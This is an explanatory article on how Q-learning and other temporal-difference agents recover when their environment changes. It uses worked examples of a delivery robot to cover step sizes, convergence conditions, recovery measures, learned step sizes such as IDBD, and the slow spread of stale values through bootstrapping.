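# How Q-learning and other temporal-difference agents adapt when their environment changes, and why they are slow

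## What does it mean for a reinforcement-learning agent to adapt to a changed environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Suppose an agent steers a delivery robot back to its charging dock. From one junction, a short corridor reaches the dock in three moves, and a longer route takes five. After some weeks of trips, the robot uses the short corridor nearly every time. Then somebody stacks pallets across the far end of it. If the agent has stopped learning, the robot will drive up to the pallets on every trip. If the agent is still learning, the robot will eventually take the longer route, but the agent may need hundreds of moves to make the switch, even though only one corridor has changed.

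Sutton and Barto (2018) simulated a case like this in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. After 1,000 time steps, they closed the short path through a small maze and opened a longer one at the other end of the barrier. The agents' accumulated reward stopped rising while they wandered behind the barrier, then rose again once they had found the new opening. These agents also learned a model of the maze and used it for extra practice, which the basic method described below does not do.

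### The environment as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description of the robot's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here, the floor squares the robot can occupy), a set of actions, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action and not on anything earlier. The agent starts out knowing neither P nor R. Its task is to make the discounted sum of future rewards as large as possible:

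r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. If reaching the dock earns a reward of 10, every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9, the short corridor is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 from the junction and the long way is worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56.

Once the agent has learned these two numbers, they are its Q-values at the junction. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the discounted future reward from taking a given action in a given state and then acting optimally. The greedy action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states.

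### One update, with numbers

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after every move. If the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in s′, the new entry is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions available in s′. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, or TD error: the gap between the old estimate and the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The step size α, also known as the learning rate, is the fraction of that error by which the entry moves.

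Now send the robot into the closed corridor. Call the last square before the dock B. Before anyone moved the pallets, driving forward from B was worth 10 and backing out was worth 8.1 (back one square, forward again, then into the dock). The robot drives forward, hits the pallets, stays on B and receives 0. The best Q-value on B is still the old 10. With α = 0.1 the calculation goes:

TD error = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1

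new Q-value = 10 + 0.1 × (−1) = 9.9

Driving forward from B is now worth 0.9⁷ × 10 = 4.78. After the collision the robot has to back out to the junction and take the long way, so the reward comes on the eighth move. The estimate of 10 was too high by 5.22, and the collision lowered it by only 0.1. The new estimate of 9.9 is still higher than the 8.1 for the alternative, so the robot drives at the pallets again.

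The small step size accounts for only part of this. The TD error was also far too small, −1 when the true error was −5.22, because the agent compared its estimate with another that was just as out of date. An estimate that was right before a change and has not yet been corrected is called a stale value. Every temporal-difference method updates one estimate from another without waiting for the completed outcome, which is called bootstrapping.

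Bootstrapping can also speed up recovery, depending on where the change is. Sutton and Barto give the example of a commuter who can predict the drive home well and then moves to a new office building, but still joins the highway at the same place. The estimates from the highway onwards are still right, so the commuter can use them to correct the prediction for the new car park on reaching the highway, without waiting to get home. In the pallet example, the stale values are instead next to the goal, and the values of all earlier states depend on them.

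### Learning one policy while following another

The maximum in the update is the value of the best next action, whether or not the robot takes it. This makes Q-learning an off-policy method, meaning that it learns the values of the greedy policy while the robot follows a somewhat different one in order to explore. Under the common epsilon-greedy rule, the robot takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and picks at random from all the actions with a small probability ε.

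The agent needs such a rule even when nothing changes. In a simulation of 2,000 random problems with ten actions each, Sutton and Barto found that a purely greedy agent settled on the best action in only about a third of them. In the rest, its early samples of the best action had given low rewards, and it never tried that action again. With ε = 0.1 the agent usually found the best action, but it could never choose it more than 91% of the time because it kept making random picks. These picks permanently lower the agent's average reward in a fixed environment, but they are useful in a changing one, where the agent has to retry rejected actions to find out whether one has become the best, even if rewards have no noise.

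Q-learning updates its estimates using the highest Q-value available in the next state. Sarsa, the best-known alternative, instead uses the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. In a simulation of a path beside a cliff, with agents choosing a random action 10% of the time (ε = 0.1), Sarsa therefore learned a longer route away from the edge. Q-learning learned the values of the shortest route, which ran along the edge, but its random moves sometimes took it over the cliff, so it collected less reward per episode.

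### Kinds of change

In a fixed environment, the transition probabilities P and the reward function R stay the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) describes a changing environment as a family of Markov decision processes that share their states and actions but differ in P, R or both. The environment switches from one member of the family to another at moments called changepoints. This description covers every case from a fixed environment, which has no changepoints, to one with a changepoint at every step.

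- Rewards or dynamics. If the dock starts to charge more slowly, R changes. If pallets block the corridor, P changes. One altered transition can make many Q-values wrong even when every reward stays as it was.
- Abrupt or drifting. Pallets appear at one moment, whereas a wheel wears down over months. Under drift the agent never gets a quiet period in which to finish learning, and the best it can do is tracking, that is, following a moving target instead of converging to a fixed answer.
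- Local or global. The pallets alter a single transition. A wet floor that makes every move slip one time in five alters all of them. A change that is local in the environment need not be local in the table, though: the closed corridor lowers the value of its own squares, of the junction, and of every square from which the best route ran through that junction.
- Announced or hidden. This one can make the whole problem go away. If a sign at the junction shows whether the corridor is open, the designer can make the sign part of the state, and the agent then faces a larger but fixed decision process with one set of Q-values for each reading.
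- One-off or recurring. If the corridor closes every Monday, a plain Q-table overwrites what it held about open days and the agent has to learn it again on Tuesday. Adding the weekday to the state turns the recurring hidden change into an announced one.

An exercise in Sutton and Barto shows how much an agent can gain from being told which condition it is in. The agent chooses between two levers, which win with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 in one condition and 0.9 and 0.8 in the other. Each step is equally likely to be in either condition, so an agent that can't see the condition wins half the time on average, whichever lever it pulls. If it can see the condition, it can pull the better lever on every step and win 55% of the time. The gain is small because the levers' probabilities differ by only 0.1 in each condition. No learning rule, however fast, could achieve this gain without the signal,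 because past steps carry no information about the next condition.

Real systems mix these types of change. In one of Padakandla's examples, an agent sets the length of the green phases at a traffic junction. Inflow varies with the time of day, which is a recurring change that the agent can track with a clock. It also varies with special events in the city, which may neither recur nor be signalled to the agent.

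### Changes that leave nothing to relearn

A change can make every Q-value wrong without changing the best policy. If the dock's reward falls from 10 to 5, all the correct Q-values halve. The short corridor is now worth 4.05 and the long way 3.28, so the robot should still take the short corridor. A frozen policy (one trained beforehand and not updated in use) still does as well as any policy can.

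An agent that keeps learning may do worse here than one that has stopped. The robot updates the short corridor's Q-value first, because that is the route it takes. Once that value falls below 6.56, the long route's outdated Q-value, the robot switches to the long route and keeps taking it until its Q-value has fallen too. If the reward had risen to 20, the robot would have stayed in the short corridor, because learning would only have raised that corridor's Q-value further above the long route's. Large TD errors after a change are therefore poor evidence that the agent needs a new policy, and correcting them one Q-value at a time can temporarily make its policy worse.

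Adding a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends doesn't change the ranking of actions, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to every value under any policy. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, every value rises by 10. Sutton and Barto set the proof as an exercise, followed by a question about tasks that do end, where the result no longer holds. Suppose the delivery robot gets a bonus of 2 for every move, and its trips end at the dock. Driving into the dock from the last square is then worth 12, but wandering forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the best policy is never to arrive.

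### Two meanings of "robust"

People use "robust" for two separate properties. They call a controller robust when its fixed policy keeps working under changed conditions, and they call an agent robust when it breaks down and then recovers by learning. Evidence for one property is not evidence for the other. For example, we can't infer how fast any agent relearns from the fact that a fixed policy still works on a wet floor.

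The delivery robot could use a frozen policy that always takes the long way round, or it could keep learning. The frozen policy never meets the pallets, but it loses 1.54 of discounted reward on every trip while the corridor is open. A learning agent collects the full 8.1 per trip until the corridor closes, performs badly for a while, and then settles near 6.56. If the reward it loses while re-adapting is equivalent to 30 trips, or about 197 units, then the learning agent comes out ahead only if the corridor was open for at least 128 trips before it closed, ignoring the reward lost to exploration. If recovery is slower or closures are more frequent, the frozen policy earns more. How quickly an agent re-adapts therefore affects whether it should learn at all once deployed.

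### Measuring the recovery

The simplest measure is the time to re-adapt, which is the number of steps from the change until performance reaches a stated share of the best possible in the changed environment. With the corridor closed, the best the robot can do from the junction is 6.56, which is 81% of the old 8.1, so an experimenter who waited for 90% of the old level would conclude that the robot never recovered, even if it were performing as well as it could.

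The reward lost during recovery is the total shortfall over that same period. Regret measures the shortfall over the whole run. For a run of T steps, Padakandla gives the usual definition of regret as the largest expected total reward that any policy could have earned from the starting state, minus the total the agent earned. Dynamic regret compares the agent with one that always follows the best policy for the current environment. It includes the reward lost after every change and the reward lost to exploration between changes.

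These measures can disagree about which of two agents adapts better. In the invented example below, the best possible reward after the change is 1 per step. Agent A earns nothing for 100 steps and then earns the maximum. Agent B's reward drops only slightly, but it improves late and keeps losing 5% of the possible reward to exploration.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step, steps 1–100 | 0 | 0.80 |
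| Reward per step, steps 101–300 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Reward per step, from step 301 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Time to re-adapt (to 90% of best) | 100 steps | 300 steps |
| Reward lost during recovery | 100 | 60 |
| Dynamic regret after 1,000 steps | 100 | 95 |
| Dynamic regret after 2,000 steps | 100 | 145 |

A re-adapts three times as fast as B, but B loses less reward. B also has lower dynamic regret until step 1,100, and higher dynamic regret after that. The comparison of re-adaptation times depends on what share of the best performance now possible counts as recovery. B never fell below 75%, and it will never reach 99%. A claim that one method "adapts faster" therefore means little without the measure, the threshold and the length of the run. All of these measures also require knowing the best performance now possible. An experimenter can compute that in a small simulation, but the operator of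 a real plant mostly has to guess it.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Q-learning comes with a well-known guarantee, and it is easy to read more into it than is there. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the Q-values converge with probability 1 to the correct ones under the following conditions. The world is a finite Markov decision process whose P and R do not change. Rewards are bounded. The agent stores each Q-value separately in a table. It tries every action in every state infinitely often. And for each state and action the step sizes shrink suitably, which means that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite:

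Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞

If the step sizes have an infinite sum, they can together overcome any wrong starting value. If their squares have a finite sum, the steps eventually become small enough for the noise to die away. A step size of 1/n at the nth visit satisfies both conditions, but after a thousand visits a new experience has a weight of only about a thousandth. A constant step size such as 0.1 breaks the second condition, so the estimates keep fluctuating with the most recent outcomes. That keeps them from settling in a fixed environment but helps them follow a changing one. Watkins and Dayan point out that when rewards and transitions are random, no method could be sure of finding the best policy without trying every action in every state infinitely many times.

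If the environment changes a finite number of times and then stays fixed, Q-learning will still eventually reach the right values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The convergence theorem holds for any starting values, so we can treat the outdated values at the last change as a new starting point. Step sizes that satisfy the theorem's two conditions from the beginning also satisfy them from any later time.

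But the theorem only guarantees convergence in the limit and does not bound how long it takes. An agent that recovers in fifty steps and one that needs fifty million both satisfy it. If the changes never stop, the assumption that P and R are fixed never holds, so the theorem does not apply.

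## How many updates does a single learned value need to catch up?

For a single value, we can calculate how long recovery takes. To look at the step size alone, without bootstrapping, suppose that the delivery robot's trip ends as soon as it plugs into a charger. No state follows, so the update shrinks to

Q ← Q + α (r − Q)

The robot can choose between two chargers. Charger A gives a reward of 10 until a fault cuts it to 0. Charger B always gives 8.

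### A constant step size

Each update removes a share α of the error, so the share that remains after n updates is (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, the value of charger A falls from 10 to 9, then to 8.1, then to 7.29. The error halves after 7 updates and drops below 5% after 29. With α = 0.01, the same reductions take 69 and 299 updates. These are updates to this one value, not time steps, so a robot that used charger A once a day would need 29 days to get the error below 5% with α = 0.1.

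Sutton and Barto write the estimate as a weighted average of past rewards. The latest reward has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. After n updates, everything the agent learned before the fault has a combined weight of (1 − α)ⁿ. So a robot with ten years of experience and one with a month's recover equally fast if both start from the same stale value.

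### Averaging over everything seen so far

That is not true of the step size 1/n, which satisfies the convergence theorem's conditions and turns the estimate into a plain average of all rewards. If the agent saw N samples before the change and k after it, the remaining share of the error is

N / (N + k)

After 1,000 old samples, the agent needs 1,000 new ones to halve the error and 19,000 to bring it down to 5%. Reaching 5% always takes 19 times as many samples as the agent had before the change, so after 10,000 old samples it takes 190,000 new ones.

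Humphrys, in *Learning rate that does not start at 1*, writes that "Q-learning automatically adapts if world/problem changes". The supporting argument is that the old samples' share of this same average goes to zero as new samples arrive. That is true in the limit, but after a long period of learning, it takes many new samples to bring that share close to zero. Humphrys also points out that any real experiment is finite, so a bias from the starting values may remain at the end.

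Sutton and Barto say that step sizes meeting the convergence conditions often make estimates converge very slowly or need a lot of tuning, and that people seldom use them outside theoretical work. One of their exercises offers a compromise, a step size of α / (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) for the nth update. It starts at 1, so the first reward replaces the arbitrary initial value, and then falls towards α. This helps only at the start of learning, because by the time a charger breaks after a thousand visits, the step size is essentially α.

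### Behaviour recovers when the ranking flips

The robot doesn't need an accurate value for charger A. It only needs that value to fall below the value of charger B. With α = 0.1 this happens on the third update, when A's value reaches 7.29, although the true value is 0. The general condition is

(1 − α)ⁿ < (B's value − A's new value) / (A's old value − A's new value)

The table shows how the number of wasted trips depends on charger B's value when the robot is greedy, rewards have no noise, and its estimate of that value is already correct.

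| Reward at charger B | Trips to A before switching, α = 0.1 | A's value at the switch (truth: 0) | Reward lost, α = 0.1 | Trips to A before switching, averaging after 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 7.29 | 24 | 251 |
| 4 | 9 | 3.87 | 36 | 1,501 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.85 | 32 | 4,001 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 0.47 | 14.5 | 19,001 |

When B is nearly as good as A used to be, the robot switches almost at once. It then stops choosing A, so A's value can stay badly wrong for years. This does no harm as long as B keeps working.

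When B is barely better than the broken charger, the robot takes about ten times as long to switch, but each wasted trip loses only 0.5. With a constant step size, the slowest recovery in the table also has the smallest total loss. A long time to re-adapt can therefore mean that the agent had little to gain by switching. With averaging, the total loss instead grows as B gets worse, from about 2,000 in the first row to about 9,500 in the last.

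All of this applies to an action that got worse, which the agent keeps choosing and therefore keeps updating. If charger B had improved to 12 instead, the robot would find out only through its rare exploratory choices, which is a separate source of delay.

### What a large step size costs

So far a larger step size has looked better in every way, and α = 1 would correct the value in a single update. That stops being true once the rewards are noisy. The variance of a weighted average of independent samples is the variance of one sample times the sum of the squared weights. For a constant step size that has run for a long time, the sum is

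α² + α²(1 − α)² + α²(1 − α)⁴ + … = α / (2 − α)

With α = 0.1, the variance of the estimate settles at 1/19 of the variance of a single sample. The estimate is then as noisy as a plain average of 19 samples, and it stays that noisy however long the agent learns.

| Step size | Updates to halve an error | Updates to get below 5% (averaging: to reach 5%) | Standard deviation of the estimate, as a share of the reward's | Plain average with the same noise |
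|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 58% | 3 samples |
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 | 23% | 19 samples |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 7% | 199 samples |
| 1/n, after 1,000 samples | 1,000 | 19,000 | 3% | 1,000 samples |

Noise affects behaviour when it reverses the ranking of two actions. Suppose that two actions differ by 0.3 in true value, that rewards vary around those values with a standard deviation of 1, and that the agent updates both equally often. If the noise is normal, the agent ranks the worse action first about 18% of the time with α = 0.1 and about 0.1% of the time with α = 0.01. A large step size helps the agent recover quickly when the environment changes, but it also makes the agent react to a run of bad luck as if the environment had changed.

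### The best constant step for a drifting value

If we know how fast the true value moves and how noisy the rewards are, we can calculate the best compromise. Suppose that between updates the true value takes a random step with mean 0 and variance q, and that each reward equals the true value plus independent noise with variance r. Call the error before an update e. The update multiplies the old error by 1 − α and lets in a share α of the noise, and then the true value moves:

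new e = (1 − α) e − α × noise + drift

In the long run the variance of the error stops changing. Calling it V, we get V = (1 − α)²V + α²r + q, and so

V = αr / (2 − α) + q / (α(2 − α))

The first term is the noise from before. The second is lag, which grows as α shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives α²r + αq − q = 0, and the positive solution is

α = (√(q² + 4qr) − q) / (2r)

With q = 0.0001 and r = 1, the best step size is about 0.01, which gives a typical error of 0.10. When drift is slow compared with noise, the formula is close to √(q/r), the standard deviation of the drift per update divided by that of the noise. A step size ten times too large is about as bad as one ten times too small, with typical errors of 0.23 and 0.22. Averaging is worse than all of these because its lag keeps growing, and its typical error is 0.58 after 10,000 updates.

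The lag term depends on the drift only through its variance. A value that jumps once in 10,000 updates on average, by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has the same q as the slow drift and therefore the same best constant step size, 0.01. But this step size suits the jumps rather badly. The agent needs 69 updates to halve the error after each jump, and then makes thousands of updates without a jump, for which an even smaller step would do. An agent that could detect the jumps would do better than one with any constant step size.

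In the simple case above, the noise term is the error that a constant step size would leave in a fixed environment. When the environment drifts, lag adds to that error. *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners* (2020) establishes a similar link between steady-state error in a fixed environment and tracking error under drift for online learning algorithms more generally.

One step size may not suit every value in the same table. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, the true values of ten actions drift by a standard deviation of 0.01 per step, and the suggested settings are α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. If rewards have the usual variance of 1, the best step size for the action the agent takes most often is near 0.01. The agent takes each of the other actions on about 1% of steps, so roughly 100 steps of drift build up between updates. That raises q to 0.01 and the best step size to about 0.095.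 The suggested α is therefore about right for these actions, but ten times too large for the one taken most often.

### Constant and shrinking steps in simulation

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) compares two Q-learning agents, one that kept α at 0.1 and one that shrank it to zero over time. Their grid world contained ten Markov decision processes with different walls and rewarding squares. On every step the world switched with probability 0.001, so each stretch lasted 1,000 steps on average. The agents could see their position but not which process was active, and both chose random actions 15% of the time. Averaged over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward.

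Abel and colleagues call this unsurprising and use it mainly to illustrate a definition. They define a problem as continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning. In the switching world, each process has its own best policy, so an agent that settles on any one policy will be wrong after the next switch. The experiment confirms that α = 0.1 beats a step size that ends at zero, which is the weakest possible baseline after a switch. It doesn't show whether 0.1 was a good choice or how long each recovery took.

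Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) pointed out in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that tracking can beat every converging method even if the environment never changes. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) describes the simulation in detail. An agent wanders at random among twenty states, ten in a black region and ten in a white one, and occasionally observes the colour. It must predict the probability of seeing black, and its only memory is a single number, w, which a logistic function converts into that probability. Since the agent spends half its time in each region, the best fixed prediction is 0.5. But the colour it last saw is a good guide to the colour it will see next, so an agent that keeps changing its prediction can do better.

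The fixed prediction had an average loss of 0.69 (cross-entropy, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, where lower is better). When the agent looked up on 80% of steps, the best constant step size was 8, which cut the loss to 0.10. With looks on 50% and 20% of steps, the best step size was 4 in both cases, and the losses were 0.24 and 0.45. Step sizes can exceed 1 because they move w rather than the probability itself. With a step size of 8, seeing black once raises w from 0 to 4 and the prediction from 0.5 to 0.98. The largest step sizes that Koop tried did worse than the fixed prediction because they drove w so far in one direction that the agent was slow to reverse it.

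The world in this experiment is fixed, but the best value of w depends on which region the agent is in, because one number can't describe both. An agent whose memory is too small for its world has to track a changing value even when the world itself doesn't change.

Koop also tried letting w decay towards 0 between looks, so that an old observation would lose influence even if no new one replaced it. This helped when looks were rare and had no effect when they were frequent. Koop notes that the test favored this method because 0 is the best long-run value of w.

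The second experiment used Go on a 5 × 5 board, with programs that evaluated a position by adding up learned weights for small patterns of stones. The converging program trained on 250,000 games against itself before each match game. The tracking program began every game with small random weights and played 10,000 practice games from the current position before each move. Its total training never exceeded its opponent's. The tracking program won 62.5% of 200 games with single-point patterns, 80.5% with patterns up to 2 × 2 and 86.5% with patterns up to 3 × 3.

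I consider this result weaker evidence about step sizes, because the tracking program also practiced only on positions that could still arise in the current game. It does support the broader claim that a good answer for the present situation can beat the best single answer for all situations. The two can also be combined: a later version, playing the program GnuGo at its weakest setting, won 5% of games with long-term weights alone, 18% with short-term weights alone, and 32% with both.

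### Learning the step size

An agent's designer rarely knows q and r, and they may differ from one value to the next. In *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, Sutton (1992) proposed IDBD (Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta), which learns a separate step size for each weight. A weight is an adjustable number that multiplies one input to a prediction. A value in a table is the simplest kind of weight, and its input is 1 whenever the agent uses that value.

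For weight i with input xᵢ and prediction error δ, IDBD does the following at each update:

βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ δ xᵢ hᵢ

αᵢ ← exp(βᵢ)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ δ xᵢ

hᵢ ← hᵢ [1 − αᵢ xᵢ²]⁺ + αᵢ δ xᵢ

The trace hᵢ is a fading sum of recent corrections to the weight, and the superscript plus means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero. The weight's step size goes up when a new correction points the same way as the recent ones, because the weight has been lagging behind, and goes down when corrections keep changing sign, because the weight has been following noise. The exponential keeps step sizes positive and lets them change by a percentage at a time. The meta-step size θ sets how fast they change.

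In the charger A example, the reward falls from 10 to 0. Suppose the agent starts with α = 0.1, h = 0 and θ = 0.01. The first error, −10, does not change α but sets h to −1. The second error is −9, and its product with h is positive, so α rises to 0.109. By the twelfth update, α has reached 0.34 and the value has fallen to 0.40, leaving 4% of the original error. A constant step size of 0.1 would need 31 updates to get that close. In a noisy environment, later errors would alternate in sign and bring α back down.

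IDBD also has to learn the step size from experience, which can take far longer than recovering from any one change. Koop ran a version of it in the black and white world with looks on half the steps. It settled on step sizes between 4.7 and 4.9, within the range of 4.25 to 5.5 that worked best in a search over constant step sizes. From the smallest starting value, it needed about 500,000 looks to get there. Learning a step size helps when similar changes keep coming. Sutton and colleagues report that IDBD had a dramatic long-term effect in the black and white world, but only a small one on a similar problem whose best solution did not change.

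### Why RMSProp and Adam do not do this job

RMSProp and Adam, two common methods for training neural networks, also give each weight its own step size. They divide a base step size by the square root of a running average of the weight's squared gradients, where the gradient is the error times the input. (Adam also smooths the gradients.) In *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) tested in simulation whether this helps a learner follow a moving target.

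Their first problem had 20 random inputs. The correct weights for 15 of them were always 0. The other five were +1 or −1, and after every 20 samples one of the five switched sign. A good learner should use a step size near 0 for the 15 and a large one for the five. IDBD learned to do so, and performed as well as a learner given the right step sizes in advance. RMSProp and Adam did slightly worse than a plain method with one step size for all the weights. They set step sizes from squared gradients, which were about equal because all 20 inputs had the same variance and shared the same error. All the weights therefore got about the same step size, whether or not they needed to change.

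The second problem was the drifting value from above, with a noise variance of 1 and a drift rate that changed every 50,000 steps. Degris and colleagues compared each method with the formula for the best step size, which they credit to a 1981 report by Sutton. IDBD followed the best step size closely, while RMSProp changed its step size in the wrong direction. If the standard deviation of the drift rises from 0.1 to 3, the best step size rises from about 0.10 to 0.91. Prediction errors become roughly three times as large even for a learner that always uses the best step size, so RMSProp would cut its step size to about a third.

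IDBD has its own serious weakness, which is that the best θ depends heavily on the scale of what it is learning. When Degris and colleagues changed the size of the switching weights from 1 to 0.1 and to 10, the best θ shifted by five orders of magnitude. The charger example shows why. If A's reward had fallen from 1 to 0 instead of from 10 to 0, both the errors and the trace would have been ten times smaller, and their product a hundred times smaller. With the same θ, the step size would have risen from 0.1 to only 0.103. The tests by Degris and colleagues also used linear prediction with a known correct answer after every step. They describe practical step-size learning for deep networks as an open question.

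### Learned step sizes for temporal-difference methods

Several researchers have adapted IDBD to temporal-difference learning, where the target is itself an estimate. The most developed version is SwiftTD, from 2024. *Swift-Sarsa* (Javed and Sutton, 2025) describes it as TD(λ), a method that passes each TD error back to recently visited states, with three additions. SwiftTD learns the step sizes, can shrink them, and limits the effective learning rate. This rate is roughly the share of an error that one update removes across all weights together. Without a limit, many individually reasonable step sizes can add up to a correction that overshoots. On prediction tasks from Atari games, SwiftTD beat the versions without these additions and was not very sensitive to its settings.

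SwiftTD only makes predictions, so Javed and Sutton combined it with Sarsa to build an agent that also chooses actions. They tested the agent in a simulation where only a few input signals matter and most of the rest are noise whose distribution changes. It learned to credit the relevant signals without being told which they were. This result is encouraging for the 15-and-five kind of problem, but it is weaker evidence about recovery after a change in rewards, because the main difficulty in this test is ignoring noise.

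Learned step sizes also lack a convergence guarantee like the one Watkins and Dayan proved for shrinking step sizes. *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion* (2025) reviews several adaptive step-size methods for temporal-difference learning and finds that none has a convergence proof or an error bound. One of them, Alpha-Bound, caps the effective step size to keep learning stable, but it can still diverge if the initial step size is large.

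## Why does a change in one place reach the other values so slowly?

Using a charger ends the robot's trip, so every visit corrects the charger's value with an actual outcome. One-step Q-learning instead moves most Q-values towards the Q-value of the next state, and if that value is stale, the update teaches the agent little or nothing about the change.

### Ten squares of corridor

Suppose the robot reaches its dock through a corridor of ten squares with no side exits, and the reward for docking falls from 10 to 0. We number the squares by their distance from the dock, so the robot enters at square 10 and docks from square 1. We ignore discounting for now, so all ten values start at 10.

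On the first pass after the change, the robot updates square 10 using the value of square 9, which is still 10, so the TD error is zero. The same happens on every square until square 1, where the robot receives a reward of 0 and the square's value drops to 9. On the second pass, the value of square 2 changes for the first time.

Let f(j, m) be the share of the change that square j has absorbed after m passes. The robot always updates square j before square j − 1, so it uses the value that square j − 1 had after the previous pass:

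f(j, m) = (1 − α) f(j, m − 1) + α f(j − 1, m − 1)

Here f(0, m) = 1, because the reward itself has changed completely, and f(j, 0) = 0 for every square. The probability of at least j successes in m independent trials, each succeeding with probability α, follows the same equation with the same starting values. This is because there are at least j successes if either the last trial fails and the earlier ones contain at least j, or the last trial succeeds and the earlier ones contain at least j − 1. The share absorbed by square j after m passes therefore equals this probability.

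We can check this by hand with α = 0.1. For square 1, the probability of at least one success in three trials is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which matches the fall from 10 to 7.29 after three updates. The fraction of the change that has reached square 2 is 0 after the first pass, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 after the second, and 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.028 after the third. The probability of at least two successes in three trials is also 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

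A success takes 1/α trials on average, so a change needs roughly j/α passes to reach square j.

| Distance from the dock | Passes to absorb half the change, α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 squares | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| 5 squares | 5 | 9 | 47 |
| 10 squares | 10 | 19 | 97 |

If the robot could turn off at the entrance towards another dock worth 5, it would still drive down the corridor 97 times before doing so. That is 970 moves, although it first received the changed reward on the tenth. A larger step size shortens the delay a lot, but even with α = 1 the entrance value does not change during the first nine passes.

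Discounting makes the total change smaller for squares further from the dock, but it does not alter the shares in the table. The calculation assumes that the robot keeps using the corridor, because the change stops spreading if the robot goes elsewhere.

### Values that prop each other up

In the corridor, the correction at least starts from a real reward and moves steadily outwards, whereas in a loop the agent can update stale values using other stale values.

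The pallets from the first example created the smallest possible loop, because driving forward from the blocked square B leaves the robot on B. With α = 0.1, each collision lowers the estimate, which starts at 10, by only 1%, so the robot hits the pallets 21 times before the estimate falls below the 8.1 for backing out. If the updates had used the true value, 4.78, five collisions would have been enough. When the robot does back out, it moves only one square before driving forward again, because its estimate for driving forward from there is 9, which is also stale.

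The general rule for a greedy action that leads back to its own state is simple. If the estimate has an error e, the target has an error of γe, so the new error is

(1 − α) e + αγe = [1 − α(1 − γ)] e

Abdallah and Kaisers (2016), in *Addressing Environment Non-Stationarity by Repeating Q-learning Updates*, derive the same factor for repeated updates of such an action. When the action leads to a different state whose value does not change, they get 1 − α. An estimate that bootstraps from itself therefore recovers more slowly, by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ). This number is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps of future reward the agent's values include.

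Two states can do the same. Suppose states X and Y lead to each other with no reward, and the agent can quit from either for a reward of 5. A goal it used to reach from them has gone, but moving still has a Q-value of 10 in both. With γ = 0.99, moving is now worth 4.95 (one move, then quitting), so the agent ought to quit at once. Instead it moves from X to Y and updates X's Q-value for moving using 0.99 × 10, then moves back and updates Y's using X's.

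If the agent updated both values together, each update would multiply them by 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999, and each value would need 693 updates to fall below 5. An agent that alternates between them needs slightly fewer, about 660 of each, because each update uses a value that has just dropped slightly. That is still some 1,300 moves, during which it receives no reward. Without bootstrapping, seven updates would have halved the value. Raising α to 1 would still leave about 70 moves, because each move would lower an estimate by only 1%.

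The maximum in the Q-learning update also slows the spread of a drop in value. Suppose three routes led from a square to the vanished goal, each with a Q-value of 10. If the agent corrects one of them, the highest Q-value on that square is still 10, so the squares before it keep learning from a target based on 10. The target drops only after the agent has corrected all three. An increase spreads faster, because a single Q-value that rises above the others raises the target immediately.

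Noise also biases the maximum upward. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher estimate is 0.5 on average. Bootstrapping then passes this overestimate back to earlier states. Switching to Sarsa removes little of either effect, since the agent's next action is usually the one with the highest estimate.

### What averaging does to a loop

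Without bootstrapping, the step size 1/n left a share N/(N + k) of the error after N old samples and k new ones. In a self-loop, the nth update only multiplies the error by 1 − (1 − γ)/n. The logarithm of the product of these factors is roughly −(1 − γ)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), and the sum in brackets grows like the logarithm of n. The error therefore shrinks like n^−(1 − γ), and the share left after a change is about

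(N / (N + k))^(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 the exponent is 0.1, so halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many samples in total. With γ = 0.99 it takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many.

The table compares four step sizes after 1,000 visits before the change. All but the constant one satisfy the conditions of the convergence theorem.

| Step size at the nth visit | Updates to halve the error, no bootstrapping | Self-loop, γ = 0.9 | Self-loop, γ = 0.99 |
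|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 69 | 693 |
| 1/n^0.8 | about 190 | about 3,500 | about 1.8 million |
| 1/n | 1,000 | about 1 million | about 10³³ |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) | 1,001 | 1,010 | 1,100 |

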